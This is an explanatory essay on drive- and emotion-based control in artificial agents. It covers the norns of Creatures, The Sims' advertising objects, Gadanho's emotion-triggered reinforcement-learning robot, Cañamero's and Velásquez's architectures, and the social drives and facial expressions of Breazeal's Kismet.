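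The reward strengthens connections that encouraged the push. A connection becomes temporarily sensitive to reward and punishment when it carries a signal to the winning action, so the reward affects the right ones. This sensitivity fades gradually, so a slightly late reward still has some effect. The next time the norn is hungry near food, "push" gets a stronger signal. Punishment strengthens connections that discourage the action.

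Each connection has two weights, one that reacts sharply to a single experience and another that slowly follows the first, like a running average. A norn that gets hurt is therefore strongly disinclined to repeat the action right away, but one bad experience doesn't deter it permanently.

A norn's brain is far too small to have a cell for every situation. Its 128 or so incoming signals can form some 11 million combinations of up to four, but the brain has only 640 cells to represent them. Grand therefore designed connections that bring no benefit to weaken until they detach and reconnect elsewhere, while useful ones stay in place. The norn gradually builds up a record of the situations that have mattered to it. It can also apply what it has learned to new objects, since a large green animal with staring eyes activates what it knows about large things, green things and things with staring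 eyes.

First-generation norns, however, are born with 19 "instincts", including one to eat when hungry. Eleven of the 19 concern obeying the player's words. An instinct is a gene that pairs a situation and an action with a reward or punishment, and the brain rehearses these pairings while the norn sleeps. When a hungry norn eats, this is therefore poor evidence that it has learned from its own meals, because the designers had already given it an instinct to eat.

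Several drives can support the same action in the decision lobe, much as they could in Tyrrell's voting network. But the norn chooses what to look at before it chooses what to do. Zucconi describes the attention lobe as receiving only what the norn perceives and what the player types, so hunger doesn't directly influence it. A hungry norn can fix its attention on a noisy toy when there is food nearby, and it can then balance its needs only by choosing among the things it can do with the toy.

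### Drives that could mutate

A norn's genes specify the layout of its brain, its chemical reactions and its instincts. The first norns had about 320 genes, each with several settings. A young norn inherits a mixture of its parents' genes, and copying errors occasionally leave out a gene, duplicate it or change one of its values. Grand and his colleagues wrote the system so that a mutation could produce a useless norn but could not crash the program. They also protected certain genes from some kinds of error.

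Most genes specify parts of the body and brain, such as a reaction or a lobe. A change to the reactions that involve fear might produce a norn that seems fearless, but there is no gene for fearlessness. Genes also specify the reactions that produce reward, so mutation could change what a norn found rewarding, not just how well it satisfied the drives Grand had given it.

In a mailing-list exchange that includes Childs (1999), *Re: Creatures game*, one participant argued that the game's populations were too small for evolution to work properly. If it did work, he expected it to produce norns that needed no food and lived forever, because the game's biology allowed both. Real animals cannot evolve to live without energy, but in Creatures energy was one more chemical under genetic control. Childs replied that players already had a lot of control over the genes and could download immortal norns.

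### What people saw the norns do

Grand and colleagues wrote that they could offer no real results, because the project was engineering and "sales figures will be our results". Creatures succeeded by that measure. Times Higher Education reported in October 1998 that it had sold 600,000 copies since 1996.

The evidence about the norns' behaviour is much weaker. The developers saw norns apparently cooperate to play with a ball, and chase each other in what looked like unrequited love. Times Higher Education's *Nine hours to live in Eden* also describes two norns bouncing a ball back and forth, and notes that a limit of ten norns per machine ruled out large-scale social evolution. But two norns that each find a ball rewarding will both keep pushing it, which looks like a game to a person watching. Grand and colleagues admitted that they could not tell how much of the social behaviour was genuine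 and how much observers read into it.

They did report that the norns "do indeed appear to learn", and that their behaviour rarely got stuck in a loop. They did not compare norns that could learn with norns that could not, or measure whether norns looked after themselves better with experience. Cells in the largest lobe were supposed to compete to represent a situation, but the competition caused problems during development and the team left it switched off.

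Opinions differed on whether the norns were alive. The technical report stops short of calling them alive, but Grand told *New Scientist* in 2000 that he was "happy to call them alive", in an interview quoted in Stanford University's *Creatures*. According to Zucconi, the biologist Richard Dawkins thought them "more a cunning illusion than living beings".

The game made people care about the norns. The Magnet's *Artificial Life* is an interview with a player known as AntiNorn, who put up a website with pictures of abused norns and copies of them to download, to see how other players would react. He had meant to keep it up for a few days, but the response was so large that he changed his mind. Their response supports using drives to form a bond with people, but it doesn't show how much the hidden chemistry contributed, because the norns were also cute, furry and able to talk.

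### The Sims

The Sims, which Maxis released in 2000, used a far simpler system and became one of the best-selling computer games of its time. The player runs a household of simulated people with needs such as hunger, energy, hygiene, fun and company. Each need has a meter that falls over time, and suitable activities refill it. The player can give orders, but Sims with "free will" switched on also choose their own activities.

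In The Sims, the objects hold the information about how to meet a need. The game's catalogue labels one cooker "Hunger: 5", which Grand Text Auto (2008) explains as its power to counteract the decline of the hunger meter. The program makes these values available to nearby Sims, which the developers called advertising. A Sim weights each advertised value by how badly it needs what the object offers, and tends to choose an object with a high score.

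Suppose that a Sim's hunger has a weight of 0.9 and its need for fun a weight of 0.3. A cooker advertising 5 for hunger scores 4.5, and a television advertising 6 for fun scores 1.8, so the Sim cooks. After the meal the weight of hunger might fall to 0.1. The cooker now scores 0.5, and the Sim watches television. (The weights here are invented, and the actual game included other considerations, such as distance.)

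This is close to Tyrrell's formula for plain drives, but it leaves out the part that depends on need alone, which kept his animal searching when it knew of no water. A Sim rarely has to search, because it lives in a furnished house and the program can go through the objects for it. An object can also advertise several benefits, which makes compromise actions possible. Forbus and Wright (2001), in *Some notes on programming objects in The Sims*, gave the example of turning a shower into a "joy booth" that also improved a Sim's fun, mood and social life.

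Will Wright, the designer of The Sims, got the idea from ants. In his earlier game SimAnt, the ants set their priorities by chemical trails in their surroundings, and in The Sims objects served the same purpose. According to PC Gamer's *Will Wright says the original Sims AI was actually too good*, Sims in the first version managed their own lives better than almost any player could. That would have been a success for a virtual animal built for research, but in a game it left the player with nothing useful to do.

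### Why games dropped the biology

The makers of Creatures had expected games to move away from conventional AI. In an article for Game Developer, they argued that large shared virtual worlds would need characters with believable behaviour, that conventional game AI was unlikely to provide it, and that copying nature was the most practical solution.

The Sims shows why they were wrong about the practical part. Both games stored an object's effects in the object itself, so a designer could add a new toy without rewriting the characters. A Sim could use the toy properly the first time, whereas a norn had to find out what it was good for and might never do so. If Sims used the toy too often, the designer could lower one number, but if norns did, the cause could be the toy, the chemistry, the genes or a particular norn's experience.

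Players also had little chance of noticing the difference. Matt Brown of Maxis made this case in a 2006 talk about The Sims 2. According to *Notes from Matt Brown's (EA/Maxis) invited talk at AIIDE 2006*, he argued that players usually mistake complicated hidden computation for random behaviour, so developers should avoid it and concentrate on making characters seem intelligent. A player who sees a hunger meter next to a cooker marked "Hunger: 5" knows why the Sim is cooking, whereas a norn that ignores its food because of a weak connection in a lobe of its brain just looks stupid.

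Brown's argument is convincing for a game in which the player looks after a whole household, but less so for Creatures. Its add-on tools let players inspect a norn's bloodstream and later edit its genes, and many players became experts. For them, the biology was a large part of the appeal. It also mattered to Grand because he wanted people to feel that they could legitimately care about his animals, and so, as he puts it on the website of his current project, "I shouldn't lie to them."

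Few other games copied Creatures, probably because most studios could get believable characters from a few need meters and a list of objects, and had no reason to build a simulated metabolism as well. Poor sales of the first game cannot explain it, since the series had three main releases by 2001. Its developer, by then renamed Creature Labs, closed around March 2003.

### Grand's second attempt

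Grand later built a robot, Lucy, which could follow people with its eyes and which he rated about as intelligent as a frog, according to How We Get To Next's *Robots vs Animals*. In 2011 he raised money from the public for a new game with "genuine artificial life". The project, now named Phantasia, is still unfinished.

Unlike the drives in Creatures, most of its drives run in two directions from a neutral point, so one chemical covers both hunger and fullness, and another covers both loneliness and overcrowding. Grand gives the details in a forum thread that began with foggygoofball's *A brief primer on the difference between Albians and Phantasians*. A very full creature has a value of −1, a very hungry one +1, and both are equally uncomfortable. The sign matters because without it, a creature that went from slightly full to slightly hungry would seem not to have changed.

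Phantasia's creatures also learn differently from norns, whose rewards strengthened whatever the whole brain had just done. Each of their many separate brain regions learns which of its own states usually lead to more comfort, and tries to reach them. A high-level region that predicts relief from eating sends requests to lower ones, which turn them into a route, then a walking direction and finally leg movements. Hunger can therefore start a search for food that the animal remembers but cannot see, which it could not do in Creatures.

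Phantasia's *Welcome back part 2* (2024) reports that by September 2024 Grand had connected all the parts of the brain, but there were "literally hundreds of parameters to tweak". The creatures could infer one another's feelings from expressions and behaviour, and one that thought its mother was sad might bring her a present. Grand still had to find settings that made them neither psychopaths nor "terminally depressed". Some of them glimpsed something behind them, looked back between their legs, and then walked around for an hour with their heads dragging along the ground. Phantasia's *Quickie updatey thingy* explains that, until a later update, the creatures could not die and only grew very weak. In his latest news, *Er, unexpected snag!*, Grand wrote that ill health had interrupted the work and that there was still no new version to play.

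## Robots that learned from artificial emotions

In the late 1990s, Sandra Gadanho and John Hallam, roboticists at the University of Edinburgh, tested their learning agent against alternatives, which the makers of Creatures had not done. Their robot's emotions were part of its controller and were not meant to be seen by spectators. They could be used to supply the reward from which the robot learned, and to determine when it should reconsider what it was doing.

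The robot was a Khepera, a small machine with two driven wheels and eight infrared sensors that detect light and nearby objects. The experiments took place in a realistic simulator with noisy sensors and unreliable movements.

### A robot that has to bump into its food

The robot moved around a closed maze with an energy source, marked by a light, in each of two opposite corners. To recharge, it had to bump into a light, which released energy for 200 time steps, and then turn round quickly, because it could take in energy only through its rear sensors. A source ran out after a few recharges and took time to recover, so the robot also had to travel between the two. A full charge lasted 20,000 steps at top speed, or 100,000 if the robot stood still.

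Gadanho gave the robot three ready-made behaviours: avoiding obstacles, seeking light and following walls. The robot had to learn when to use each. None of the behaviours was reliable, and following walls sometimes left the robot stuck. It was also supposed to avoid collisions, but could not eat without one.

Eliott (2010), in *Aprendizado Autônomo para Robôs Móveis Baseado em Emoções Artificiais*, rebuilt the controller and set out its calculations. The controller has eight internal variables, called feelings, which range from 0 to 1. Hunger is the missing share of the robot's energy. Pain appears only during a collision and grows with the number of sensors up against something. Restlessness rises while the robot stays in one place, falls when it covers ground, and returns to zero whenever it re-evaluates its behaviour. Temperature rises when the motors work hard. The other four represent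 recharging, the energy available from a light (the "smell" of food), the brightness of the light (warmth) and the nearness of obstacles.

The controller calculates each emotion as a weighted sum of the feelings plus a small constant. This calculation does not use the nearness of obstacles.

| | Happiness | Sadness | Fear | Anger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hunger | −0.2 | 0.7 | −0.2 | 0.2 |
| Pain | −0.3 | 0 | 0.7 | 0.1 |
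| Restlessness | −0.2 | 0.1 | −0.2 | 0.7 |
| Temperature | 0.2 | −0.2 | 0.1 | −0.2 |
| Recharging | 0.4 | −0.4 | −0.2 | −0.2 |
| Smell | 0.3 | 0 | −0.2 | 0 |
| Warmth | 0 | −0.2 | 0 | 0 |
| Constant | 0.1 | −0.1 | 0 | 0 |

Hunger therefore makes the robot sad, pain makes it afraid and restlessness makes it angry. The strongest emotion is dominant if it exceeds 0.2. Otherwise, the robot's state is neutral. Suppose hunger is 0.8 and the other feelings are zero. Sadness is 0.7 × 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.46, so it is dominant. If the robot then crashes and pain jumps to 0.9, fear rises to 0.7 × 0.9 − 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.47 and narrowly replaces sadness as the dominant emotion.

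Artificial hormones make the emotions last. Seven of the feelings each have a hormone, and the controller adds 0.9 times the hormone's level to the sensor reading for that feeling. An active emotion pushes the hormones towards the pattern of feelings that produced it. Fear, for example, raises the pain hormone, so the robot still registers pain after it has freed itself from a wall, and its fear fades gradually. Once the emotion has gone, the hormone takes about 170 steps to fall by half. Fear also lowers the hunger hormone, so a frightened robot registers less hunger than its battery level alone would produce.

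### Emotion as a reward

The robot used Q-learning, a standard form of reinforcement learning that estimates how much reward each option will bring in the long run. Three small neural networks, one for each behaviour, made these estimates from the feelings. The robot usually chose the behaviour with the highest estimate and sometimes tried another.

The reward was the strength of the dominant emotion, counted as positive for happiness and negative for sadness, fear and anger. A neutral state gave no reward. Gadanho and Hallam (1997), in *The Role of Emotions*, reported that emotion was "not very helpful" as a reward, although it seems a natural choice because emotions feel good or bad and people tend to repeat what felt good. They reported that a reward based on simple raw sensations was "much more successful".

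The example above suggests one possible reason. The hungry robot's reward was −0.46 before the crash and −0.47 during it. Only the dominant emotion counts, so fear replaced sadness and the reward barely changed. A reward that subtracted separate amounts for hunger and pain would have dropped clearly during the collision. The hormones could cause a second problem by prolonging the punishment after the robot has correctly backed away. The 1997 controller may not have used exactly these weights, but any rule that reduces several needs to one dominant emotion discards information that a learner could use.

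### Emotion as a signal to choose again

Gadanho and Hallam had more success using emotion to interrupt behaviour, the role Simon had given it thirty years earlier. In most textbook reinforcement learning problems, the agent moves one square on a grid with each action and then chooses again. A robot following a wall has no such natural point for a new choice. If it chooses afresh at every step, no behaviour lasts long enough to achieve anything, and the robot cannot tell which one led to the reward. If it waits too long, it follows the wall past its food until its battery is empty.

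Their controller therefore made a new choice and updated its estimates when a different emotion became dominant or when the strength of the current one moved well outside its recent range. If neither happened for 10,000 steps, it chose again anyway. A crash, a sudden release of energy or the end of either would trigger a decision, but a long, uneventful trip along a wall would not.

Gadanho also tried controllers that reconsidered at fixed intervals of 10, 35, 60 and 110 steps, of which 35 worked best. According to Eliott, the emotional trigger kept the robot's energy about as high as the 35-step timer did, with fewer collisions and fewer learning events. Gadanho and Hallam (1999) therefore claimed in *Emotion-triggered Learning in Autonomous Robot Control* that the trigger made learning more efficient. The test was fair because the timer had been tuned for the task, but the gain was modest.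 Gadanho cautioned that the timer's results might depend on this maze, where the robot has to persist with one behaviour to get from one light to the other.

### ALEC and the removal of the emotions

Gadanho later moved to Lisbon and redesigned the controller. Gadanho (2003), in *Learning Behavior-Selection by Emotions and Cognition in a Multi-Goal Robot Task*, replaced the four emotions with what she called a goal system. It had three homeostatic variables: energy, welfare (which drops during collisions) and activity (which drops when the robot stays still). Their weights were 1.0, 0.6 and 0.4. At each step the controller combined them into a single value for well-being, which served as the reward:

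well-being = 0.6 × current state + changes of state + 0.2 × predicted changes

The current state counts as 1 if every variable is on target or improving, and otherwise as the negative of the largest weighted deviation. A change of state brings a one-off bonus or penalty, such as −0.4 when energy leaves its target range. Predictions come from cues such as a brightening light, which suggests that food is near.

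A robot with no problems and nothing in prospect thus receives 0.6 per step. If its energy drops to 0.59, just below the limit of 0.6, it is 0.31 short of the optimal range, which begins at 0.9. The largest possible deviation is 0.9, so the robot's relative deviation is about 0.34. Its well-being falls to 0.6 × (−0.34) − 0.4, or roughly −0.6, for one step, then stays near −0.2 until its energy starts to rise.

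Gadanho compared the one-off terms to emotions, likening a variable reaching its target to happiness and leaving it to sadness. Actual and predicted changes in the variables also triggered new choices, as changes of emotion had done before.

The full system, ALEC (Asynchronous Learning by Emotion and Cognition), added learned rules, which were meant to correct the neural networks' tendency to treat similar situations alike even when their outcomes are opposite. When a behaviour worked, the program stored a rule such as "if energy is above 0.6, welfare is low and obstacles are dense, avoid obstacles". It widened rules that continued to succeed and narrowed or deleted those that failed. When a rule applied, it added 1.0 to the estimate for its behaviour, which made that behaviour more likely but not certain.

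Each controller ran for 100 trials of three million steps. The table gives averages over the last 500,000 steps. An energy level of 1 is a full battery.

| Controller | Energy | Steps with collisions |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice every 35 steps | 0.02 | 3.74% |
| Original emotional controller | 0.54 | 2.14% |
| Goal system without rules | 0.61 | 1.21% |
| ALEC | 0.69 | 0.74% |
| ALEC, only the rules learn | 0.48 | 0.83% |
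| ALEC, nothing learns | 0.25 | 1.20% |
| ALEC, new choices at fixed intervals | 0.09 | 4.36% |

ALEC did best, and both kinds of learning contributed. Gadanho's "emotional learning" is Q-learning with neural networks, and her "cognitive learning" is the collection of rules. She likens the networks' estimates to the gut feelings that, according to the neurologist Antonio Damasio, help people choose between options. The experiment shows that two learning methods with different weaknesses worked better together than either did alone, and this result does not depend on what the methods are called.

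For this robot, the timing of choices mattered more than learning. The version of ALEC that learned but made new choices at fixed intervals kept its battery at only 0.09. The version that chose more or less blindly, without learning, but did so at meaningful moments reached 0.25, with far fewer collisions. The gap was much smaller in the earlier comparison, where a tuned timer maintained energy about as well as the emotional trigger, so the size of the benefit of good timing depends on the rest of the controller.

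Gadanho also removed parts of the goal system one at a time. Without rewards for changes of state, final energy was 0.57 instead of 0.61, and without rewards for predicted changes it was 0.62. Learning took longer in both cases, but the robot became about equally competent. When she stopped predicted changes from triggering new choices, energy fell to zero. Robots without the energy predictions travelled round the maze, passing their food, and robots without the activity predictions eventually stopped. As in the work with Hallam, the emotion-like events were far more useful as interrupts than as rewards.

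Those interrupts relied on a good deal of the designer's knowledge. Gadanho programmed the controller to treat a change in light as a possible sign of food and a change in available energy as more important still. A robot without this information would have had to learn which events mattered, a harder problem that these experiments did not address. All the results also come from one task, for which she had designed the original emotional controller.

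### Hormones in Cañamero's creatures

Lola Cañamero, a researcher in artificial life, used emotion to change how an agent perceives its own body and surroundings. In the late 1990s she built simulated creatures called Abbotts, which lived in a two-dimensional world with food, water and enemies. An Abbott had bodily variables such as blood sugar and temperature, each with a set point. When a variable deviated from its set point, it produced a drive, and the strongest drive organised the Abbott's behaviour.

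Emotions could influence this competition without replacing it. Particular events or bodily patterns activated an emotion, which released artificial hormones that changed the values the drives depended on. A happy Abbott released a substance modelled on endorphin that reduced its perception of pain. Suppose, using invented numbers, that pain gives the drive for self-protection a strength of 0.6, so the creature withdraws even though its drive to get warm has a strength of 0.5. If the hormone lowers its perceived pain enough to reduce self-protection to 0.4, the creature looks for warmth instead, although the injury and the selection rule have not changed.

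This is a gain setting, which changes how strongly an input counts without changing what the system does with it. Cañamero and Orlando Avila-García later tried the idea on robots that had to share two resources with a competitor. A drive system that suits a robot living alone can do badly here, because a rival may block the food. They added a simulated hormone that altered how strongly the robot perceived the stimuli around it, and this changed its behaviour towards the competitor without new rules about rivals.

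Gadanho's robot also had hormones, but they mainly made an emotion outlast its cause, and the emotion then fed into learning. An Abbott's hormones directly affect its next decision, so they can be useful even to an agent that doesn't learn.

### Velásquez's Cathexis

Juan Velásquez developed Cathexis at MIT in the second half of the 1990s. Moerland, Broekens and Jonker (2017), in *Emotion in Reinforcement Learning Agents and Robots*, count it among the earliest architectures of its kind. Cathexis had six emotions, taken from the psychologist Paul Ekman's work on facial expressions: anger, fear, joy, sadness, surprise and disgust. Velásquez used it to control a robot pet called Yuppy. Cathexis also influenced the robot head Kismet.

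Each emotion in Cathexis is a small process that looks for its own causes and updates its own intensity. In outline:

new intensity = what remains of the old intensity + present causes + support from other emotions − inhibition from other emotions

An emotion's causes may include drives and sensations as well as judgements about events. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that fear has decayed from 0.5 to 0.4, a loud noise adds 0.3 and mild happiness subtracts 0.1. Fear is now 0.6. Once an emotion passes its threshold, it adds to the value of suitable behaviours, such as fleeing, and the behaviour with the highest value takes control. Low intensities that persist below the threshold serve as moods, which make the matching emotion easier to trigger. Yuppy could also learn to associate an emotion with whatever it perceived when the emotion arose, so a harmless stimulus might later trigger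 fear.

An emotion in Cathexis is thus one more influence on action selection, with a memory and with rivals that can suppress it. Gadanho pointed out that in Velásquez's system and others like it, drives monitor the homeostatic variables and trigger behaviour that the designer made to correct them, whereas her robot has to learn which behaviour corrects which variable. The evidence for Cathexis also differs in kind, since it consists mainly of demonstrations of what the agents did. These cannot show whether an agent would have done just as well with drives alone, even when its behaviour looks convincingly emotional, as when a pet robot learns to avoid someone who has frightened it.

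### Whether emotion adds anything to control

A sceptic can describe all these systems without using the word emotion. In Gadanho and Hallam's system, fear is a weighted sum that supplies a reward and sometimes an interrupt. In Cañamero's, happiness is a multiplier on pain, and in Velásquez's, fear is a decaying number that raises the value of fleeing. If a programmer renamed these variables A, B and C, the systems would behave the same way.

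The same is true of hunger, though, and few people object to calling a robot's energy deficit hunger. Renaming shows that the program doesn't depend on the word, but the word might still have helped the engineer think of a mechanism worth building. Gadanho's interrupts are a good example. She and Hallam took from the psychology of emotion the idea that one system could both reward behaviour and interrupt it, and the interrupting turned out to be valuable. Other roboticists had approached the timing problem by ending an action whenever perception changed, but readings from noisy sensors change all the time. An emotion compresses many readings into a few numbers that represent the robot's needs, and changes in those numbers are more likely to matter. *Exploring the Role of Emotions in Autonomous Robot Learning* (Gadanho and Hallam, 1998) had similarly suggested that emotions help divide a task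 into manageable parts by focusing attention on whatever is relevant at the time.

Gadanho's later results support the sceptical view. When she removed the named emotions and kept only the functions she thought the robot needed, it had more energy and fewer collisions. This shows that the robot could do without the named emotions, but it doesn't prove that they had made its performance worse, because the new version changed several things at once.

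Cañamero accepts much of this. She advised designers not to give an agent more emotion than it needs to deal with its environment, and a simple agent in a simple world may need none. In her account, drives determine which action an agent takes, and emotions act as a second level of control by adjusting the drives, so that the agent can cope with changing circumstances using the same set of drives. She also found that pleasure can do more than serve as a reward. In later experiments with a colleague, pleasure directly affected a robot's choices and helped it stay within its limits, even when the pleasure was unrelated to meeting a need.

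O'Bryne, who built robots that acted as predator and prey, gives a more radical answer in *Emotions, Motivation-Based Action Selection and Dynamic Environments*, arguing that emotion is best thought of as emerging from interactions between brain, body and environment. On this view, no single variable or line of code contains the prey robot's fear. But if "fear" is just a name for everything the robot does when a predator is near, it cannot also explain why the robot does it.

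Researchers have also applied emotional terms to quantities that a learning program computes anyway. Q-learning corrects its estimates by the difference between what it expected and what it got:

error = reward + discounted value of the best next option − previous estimate

Broekens and Chetouani (2021), in *Towards Transparent Robot Learning through TDRL-based Emotional Expressions*, propose using signals of this kind to drive a robot's emotional expressions. The robot expresses a positive error (things went better than expected) as joy and a negative one as distress. These expressions are meant to show people how the robot's learning is going. They need not improve the learning itself, so emotion has a clear use here even if the sceptic is right about control.

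The literature is larger than these cases suggest. Moerland and colleagues found 52 papers that combined emotion with reinforcement learning, scattered between machine learning and the modelling of emotion, with no common framework. The survey distinguishes three reasons for this work: making learning more efficient, communicating with people and testing psychological theories. An agent can succeed at either of the last two without learning any faster, so the 52 papers are not necessarily 52 cases in which emotion improved learning.

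Claims about control should be tested by comparing the agent with an otherwise identical one that has the same information and the same amount of tuning but no emotion. Gadanho came close when she replaced her emotional trigger with a timer. Cañamero's idea of a second level of control needs a different test, because its distinctive claim is that one state, such as fear, should shift many settings together. An engineer could give one robot a hormone that changes its perception, drives and persistence at once, and give another the same adjustable settings without the hormone to link them. If the first robot adapted faster or needed less tuning, "emotion" would be a good name for something that a reward, an interrupt and a gain do not provide separately.

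## Kismet: a robot head with social drives

Kismet was a robot head that Cynthia Breazeal built at MIT's Artificial Intelligence Laboratory in the late 1990s. It ran off a power cable, so unlike Gadanho's robot it didn't have to keep a battery charged, and its needs were mostly social. Breazeal designed it to seek out people and toys, to avoid them when they came too close or moved too fast, and to show on its face whether it needed to seek them out or avoid them.

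Kismet is about one and a half times the size of an adult's head. Of its 21 independent movements, three direct its gaze, three turn and tilt its head, and 15 move its eyelids, eyebrows, lips and ears. It sees through four cameras, hears through a microphone that the visitor wears, and babbles like a baby. It has no arms or body, so almost anything it needs has to come from a person.

Kismet's emotions therefore serve mainly to communicate, whereas Gadanho's robot did not use emotions for communication at all. Breazeal took part of the design from Velásquez's Cathexis, but his robots mainly had to survive, while Kismet was surrounded by well-meaning people and could spend most of its time playing.

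### The infant as a model

The idea behind Kismet came from research on mothers and infants. Breazeal's 1998 paper *Regulating Human-Robot Interaction using “emotions”, “drives” and facial expressions* describes how a baby influences its mother long before it can talk. Soon after birth, the baby can make many facial expressions, which its mother takes as signs of how it feels. She carries on as before if the baby looks content and becomes livelier if it seems to lose interest. The baby's expressions thus keep the interaction at a level it can cope with.

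A young baby doesn't know what its expressions mean to its mother. Breazeal cites experiments by the psychologist Kaye, who argued that the mother supplies all the meaning. She treats the baby as if it already knew what it was communicating, and because she responds consistently, the baby can discover which of its actions bring which response. This helps the baby learn to communicate, and over time the two settle on different cries for pain, fear and attention.

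Breazeal wanted people to do the same for a robot. The MIT AI Lab's *Closing Address* describes the plan as building a robot with infant-like abilities and learning algorithms, then letting it acquire social competence through experience. Kismet's drives were meant to keep each encounter suitable for learning, so that the robot got neither too little stimulation nor too much.

### Drives with too little and too much

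Each drive, emotion and behaviour in Kismet's program is a simple unit. The program calculates the unit's activation, *x*, as a weighted sum of its inputs plus a constant:

*x* = (*w*₁*i*₁ + *w*₂*i*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*i*ₙ) + *b*

Each *i* is an input from a sensor or another unit, each *w* is the weight of that input, and *b* is a bias that makes the unit easier or harder to activate. An input with a negative weight inhibits the unit. When *x* exceeds a threshold, the unit becomes active and can pass activation to other units, send them messages or move part of the robot. Breazeal took the idea of spreading activation from Maes, whose network had done badly in Tyrrell's simulation. Kismet, however, had far fewer needs to balance than Tyrrell's simulated animal.

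A drive can range from a negative maximum to a positive one, with the desired level in between. It climbs steadily when nothing happens and falls when the robot gets the right kind of stimulation. Breazeal divides the range into three regimes:

| Regime | Cause | Effect on the robot |
|---|---|---|
| Under-stimulated (high positive values) | Nothing suitable is present, or it is too weak | Looks bored, later sad, and searches |
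| Homeostatic (values near the desired level) | Suitable stimulation of moderate strength | Looks content and keeps playing |
| Overwhelmed (high negative values) | Stimulation that is too close, too fast or too strong | Looks distressed and withdraws |

Most drives in earlier robots could be unsatisfied in only one direction. The mantis robot, for example, could be hungry but never too full. Kismet's drives can be unsatisfied in both directions, so a visitor who crowds the robot is as bad as an empty room. A norn in Creatures could also be either lonely or overcrowded, but Kismet uses only one variable for both.

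The 1998 design had four drives. The social drive ran from lonely to "asocial", and playing face to face with a person satisfied it. The stimulation drive ran from bored to confused, and toys or even the robot's own voice could satisfy it. The security drive depended on the robot's predictions of what would happen next. The robot became too secure and needed a surprise if they always came true, and became insecure if they kept failing. The fatigue drive grew while the robot was awake until it had to sleep.

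By 2003 Breazeal had removed the security drive, leaving the other three. She probably did so because it depended on predictions that Kismet was meant to learn from experience but was not yet learning.

Sleep returned every drive to its homeostatic regime. If people ignored Kismet's signs of distress, it became increasingly upset, showed extreme anger, and then fell asleep and woke up content. Breazeal compares this to an infant who falls asleep after a tantrum. As in Lorenz's model, a drive could be satisfied without meeting the need, because sleep relieved Kismet's loneliness without any contact with people. This did Kismet no harm, because its loneliness was only a number that Breazeal had programmed to rise.

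### One visit in numbers

Suppose, using invented numbers, the social drive runs from −100 to 100 and its homeostatic regime lies between −30 and 30. The behaviour "play with people" has two inputs, the social drive with a weight of 0.5 and the strength of the human stimulus with a weight of 1. Its bias is zero and its threshold is 50.

| Situation | Social drive | Human stimulus | Activation of "play with people" |
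|---|---|---|---|
| The room has been empty for some time | 80 | 0 | 40 |
| A person sits down at a comfortable distance | 80 | 40 | 80 |
| They have played for a while | 20 | 40 | 50 |
| The person leans in very close | −50 | 80 | 55 |
| The robot has turned away | −50 | 0 | −25 |

In the empty room the drive is strong, but without a person the behaviour's activation stays below its threshold. Kismet looks around for a face, and its own face gradually turns sad. When somebody sits down, the activation jumps to 80 and the robot plays, which lowers the drive. By the time the drive reaches 20, the activation has fallen to 50 and is no longer above the threshold, so the robot stops playing until the drive has risen a little. As long as the person stays at that distance, the drive hovers around 20 and Kismet looks content.

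When the person leans in, the stimulus becomes strong enough to keep the behaviour active by itself, even though the robot no longer needs company, and the drive falls below zero into the overwhelmed regime. Kismet looks distressed, then closes its eyes and turns its head away. With the person out of sight, the stimulus disappears and the drive begins to recover. Time's *The Machine Nurturer* describes the robot pulling away like this when visitors came too near for its cameras to see them well.

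In Breazeal's first tests, the person playing with Kismet moved sliders on a computer screen to tell the program what the robot was supposed to be seeing, instead of sitting in front of its cameras. The robot could already move its eyes to look around, but it had only eyebrows and ears for facial expressions. The tests showed that the drives, emotions and expressions worked together as she had designed them to, but not whether people would respond to a real face in the right way.

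### From drives to a face

In the 1998 version, each regime of a drive fed particular emotions, and conflicting emotions such as happiness and sadness inhibited each other. Breazeal (2003), in *Emotion and sociable humanoid robots*, describes a more elaborate system in which the program rates everything that matters to the robot on three scales from −1,250 to 1,250:

- **Arousal:** how exciting or calming it is.
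- **Valence:** how pleasant or unpleasant it is.
- **Stance:** how far the robot should approach it or withdraw from it.

A toy that comes at the robot fast and close gets 1,200 for arousal, −1,000 for valence and −1,000 for stance. Praise gets a positive valence and slightly high arousal. The drives use the same scales, so an under-stimulated drive adds low arousal and negative valence, and an overwhelmed one adds high arousal and negative valence. Breazeal calls the three numbers a "common currency" because they let the program combine the effects of a tone of voice, a lack of company and a failed attempt to reach a toy.

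Arousal and valence came from the psychologist James Russell, who used them to map human facial expressions. Anger and fear lie close together on his map because both are unpleasant and highly aroused. But an angry animal attacks while a frightened one flees, so a small error could trigger the wrong response in a robot. Breazeal added stance to separate the two emotions.

At first the program simply averaged all the ratings, and this failed when the robot was tired. Suppose that fatigue contributes an arousal of −1,000 (an invented figure) when a threatening toy contributes 1,200. The average is 100, close to neutral, so the robot does not become afraid and does not protect itself. Breazeal's solution was to give each emotion its own filter. The filter for fear lets through only high arousal, negative valence and a withdrawing stance, so the tiredness no longer dilutes the threat. The strength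 of an emotion is then, in outline:

activation = match with the filtered ratings + fixed offset + persistence − decay

The persistence term keeps the robot from switching rapidly between emotions, and decay returns an emotion to its normal level within seconds. The drives change more slowly and act like a background mood.

Only the emotion with the highest activation takes effect. In Gadanho's robot, reducing several needs to one dominant emotion may have removed information that the learner could have used. On Kismet, the same rule makes the face easier to read, because it shows one emotion at a time. The face can still show intermediate expressions, because the program blends nine poses, six for the ends of the three scales and three for anger, fear and disgust. If arousal is three quarters of the way up its scale, for example, that part of the blend is three quarters the high-arousal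 pose and one quarter the low-arousal pose.

Each of Kismet's emotions has two thresholds, a lower one for showing the emotion and a higher one for acting on it. If a person shakes a toy in front of Kismet, it looks frightened before it turns away, which gives the person a chance to stop. Kismet's emotions are meant to interrupt what the person is doing, unlike those of Gadanho's robot, which interrupted the robot itself.

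### How well people read the face

Breazeal tested the expressions with two small groups, mostly 12-year-olds. Seventeen people looked at photographs of seven expressions and chose the best of ten labels for each. Another seven watched video clips, in which Kismet also moved its head and neck, and chose from seven labels.

| Expression | Photographs (17 people) | Video (7 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Sorrow | 83% | 86% |
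| Joy | 82% | 57% |
| Surprise | 82% | 71% |
| Anger | 77% | 86% |
| Disgust | 71% | 86% |
| Stern | 54% | not tested |
| Fear | 47% | 86% |
| Interest | not tested | 71% |
| Average | 71% | 78% |
| Pure guessing | 10% | 14% |

People did much better than chance at reading Kismet's expressions. Several mistook its fear for joy, probably because the ends of its lips curved up slightly where they met the motors. Breazeal compares the averages with those for Feelix, a Lego face that Cañamero built with a colleague. Adults read Feelix's expressions correctly 55 per cent of the time and children 48 per cent.

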